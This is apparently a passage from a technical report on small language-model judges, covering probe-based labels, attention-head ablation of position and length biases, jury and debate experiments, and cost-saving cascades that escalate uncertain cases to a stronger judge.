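|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
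| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when length alone predicts about 75% or more of the labels. Researchers can check this on the same labelled sample before training a probe.

They also edited the activations of 41 judges to find where the biases arise. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, cut position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads cut it by about 3%. Length bias followed a direction in the activations. Removing that direction changed the bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but left agreement with people unchanged, so removing a judge's preference for length may not make it better at recognising quality.

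Probes can also supply training labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student on LLMBar pairs. The student ranked 46.3% of 80 test pairs correctly when trained on a small judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on a probe's labels, and 82.5% when trained on human labels. It may mostly have learned to favour short answers, since choosing the shorter answer does about as well on this benchmark. On RewardBench 2, switching from the judge's verdicts to the probe's labels raised accuracy only from 90.6% to 93.1%.

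These averages pool judges with 0.36 billion to over 100 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a typical small judge gains. The results also differ from those of the rubric study with Qwen3 judges, in which probes did far better than written verdicts on single answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage for probes on two rubric tasks, but each task had only 80 human scores. The Qwen3 probes learned from GPT-4o's labels and were tested on more of them, and those labels may be easier to predict than human scores.

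### Juries and debate

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. If half of each judge's errors are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the vote is right about 87% of the time.

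In practice, good small judges share most of their errors. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible three-judge juries from their five best judges. The best jury (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus) was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 points better than Phi-4 alone. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the jury would have been about 97% accurate. Some of the shared errors may be faults in the answer key, which no jury could correct, but a gain of 0.06 points still doesn't justify three times the computation.

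Debate lowered accuracy. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. The best debate, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, was 87.04% accurate, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. The best debate between different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge that was right can switch after seeing a confident wrong verdict. They tested only one debate procedure, and only on right-or-wrong verdicts, so debate might still help with open-ended answers.

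Juries help more when their members have opposite biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined the smaller model from each of five families to judge safety. The jury agreed with people on 70% of pairs, compared with 62% to 69% for its individual members. Only one member, Llama 3 8B, is known to be small by this report's standard.

Their most robust jury contained no small model. It combined Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus, partly because Llama leaned towards the first answer by 18 points and Claude towards the second by 16. The jury was much less sensitive to surface features than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it. This is partly because a majority vote cannot remove a bias that most members share. Command R Plus also leaned towards the first answer, by 13 points, and Llama and Claude both favoured apologies.

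### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases where it is confident and a stronger judge decides the rest. The average cost per case is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap judge, c₂ that of the stronger one, and e the share of cases passed on.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade from JEV to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. JEV returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It judged every pair in both orders, and the cascade accepted its verdict if the averaged probability was at least 0.9, a threshold fixed in advance on 96 labelled pairs.

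JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12.18. For 100,000 pairs, GPT-6 alone would cost $1,218. JEV would cost $8.80 to judge each pair in both orders, and sending 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6 would add $384, for a total of about $393, or 32% of the cost of GPT-6 alone. The actual figure was 41%, because the cascade sent GPT-6 more of the JudgeBench pairs, which also cost more to judge. The first judge's price hardly matters here, since even a free judge saves little if most of its cases have to go to the second judge.

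| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Passed on | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |

A cascade can beat its stronger judge if the weaker one is right on some cases the stronger one gets wrong. But the lead on RewardBench may partly reflect errors in the benchmark. A human reviewer examined 29 cases in which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, and favoured GPT-6 in 17 and JEV in 5.

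JEV is a hosted service from the company TypeSafe, not a small open-weight judge. Li and colleagues also tried open models as the first judge, choosing each threshold in the same way. The table shows how many verdicts the cascade accepted and how many points its accuracy was above or below that of GPT-6 alone.

| First judge | Accepted, RewardBench | Difference | Accepted, JudgeBench | Difference |
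|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV (hosted) | 75.2% | +1.27 | 35.2% | −0.74 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 76.4% | +2.84 | 33.7% | −6.67 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.8% | +0.30 | 19.6% | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | +0.15 | 3.7% | −0.37 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, is the only one of these known to be both small and open. It was an excellent first judge for ordinary pairs, but on hard ones it was often confident and wrong. The two larger Qwen models were safer but escalated so many cases that they saved much less. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a worse result for another open first judge, whose confidence was so low that the cascade escalated 92% to 100% of cases. The prospects for open first judges may be improving, since Li and colleagues note that the best open-weight models of JEV's type now match its accuracy, but a useful first judge must also have low confidence when it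 is wrong.

The threshold needs labels from the task at hand. When the fallback was GPT-5.6 Sol, the 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter rule. For each of n labelled pairs, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts a threshold only if

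$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where d̄ is the average of d and s_d its standard deviation. This keeps even a pessimistic estimate of the loss within two points. With about 100 labels, it cut the risk of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5%. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it passed on 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a related method that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the cases a judge decides.

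Escalation cannot correct a bias that makes the first judge confident in wrong verdicts, because only low-confidence verdicts go to the stronger judge. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, its error rate was 1.5% if the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% if the worse answer was more elaborate. The two judges may also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three inexpensive language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident mistakes.

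Passing cases to a closed model also gives up the privacy and reproducibility of a local judge. A large open-weight model keeps both if the researcher has the hardware to run it.
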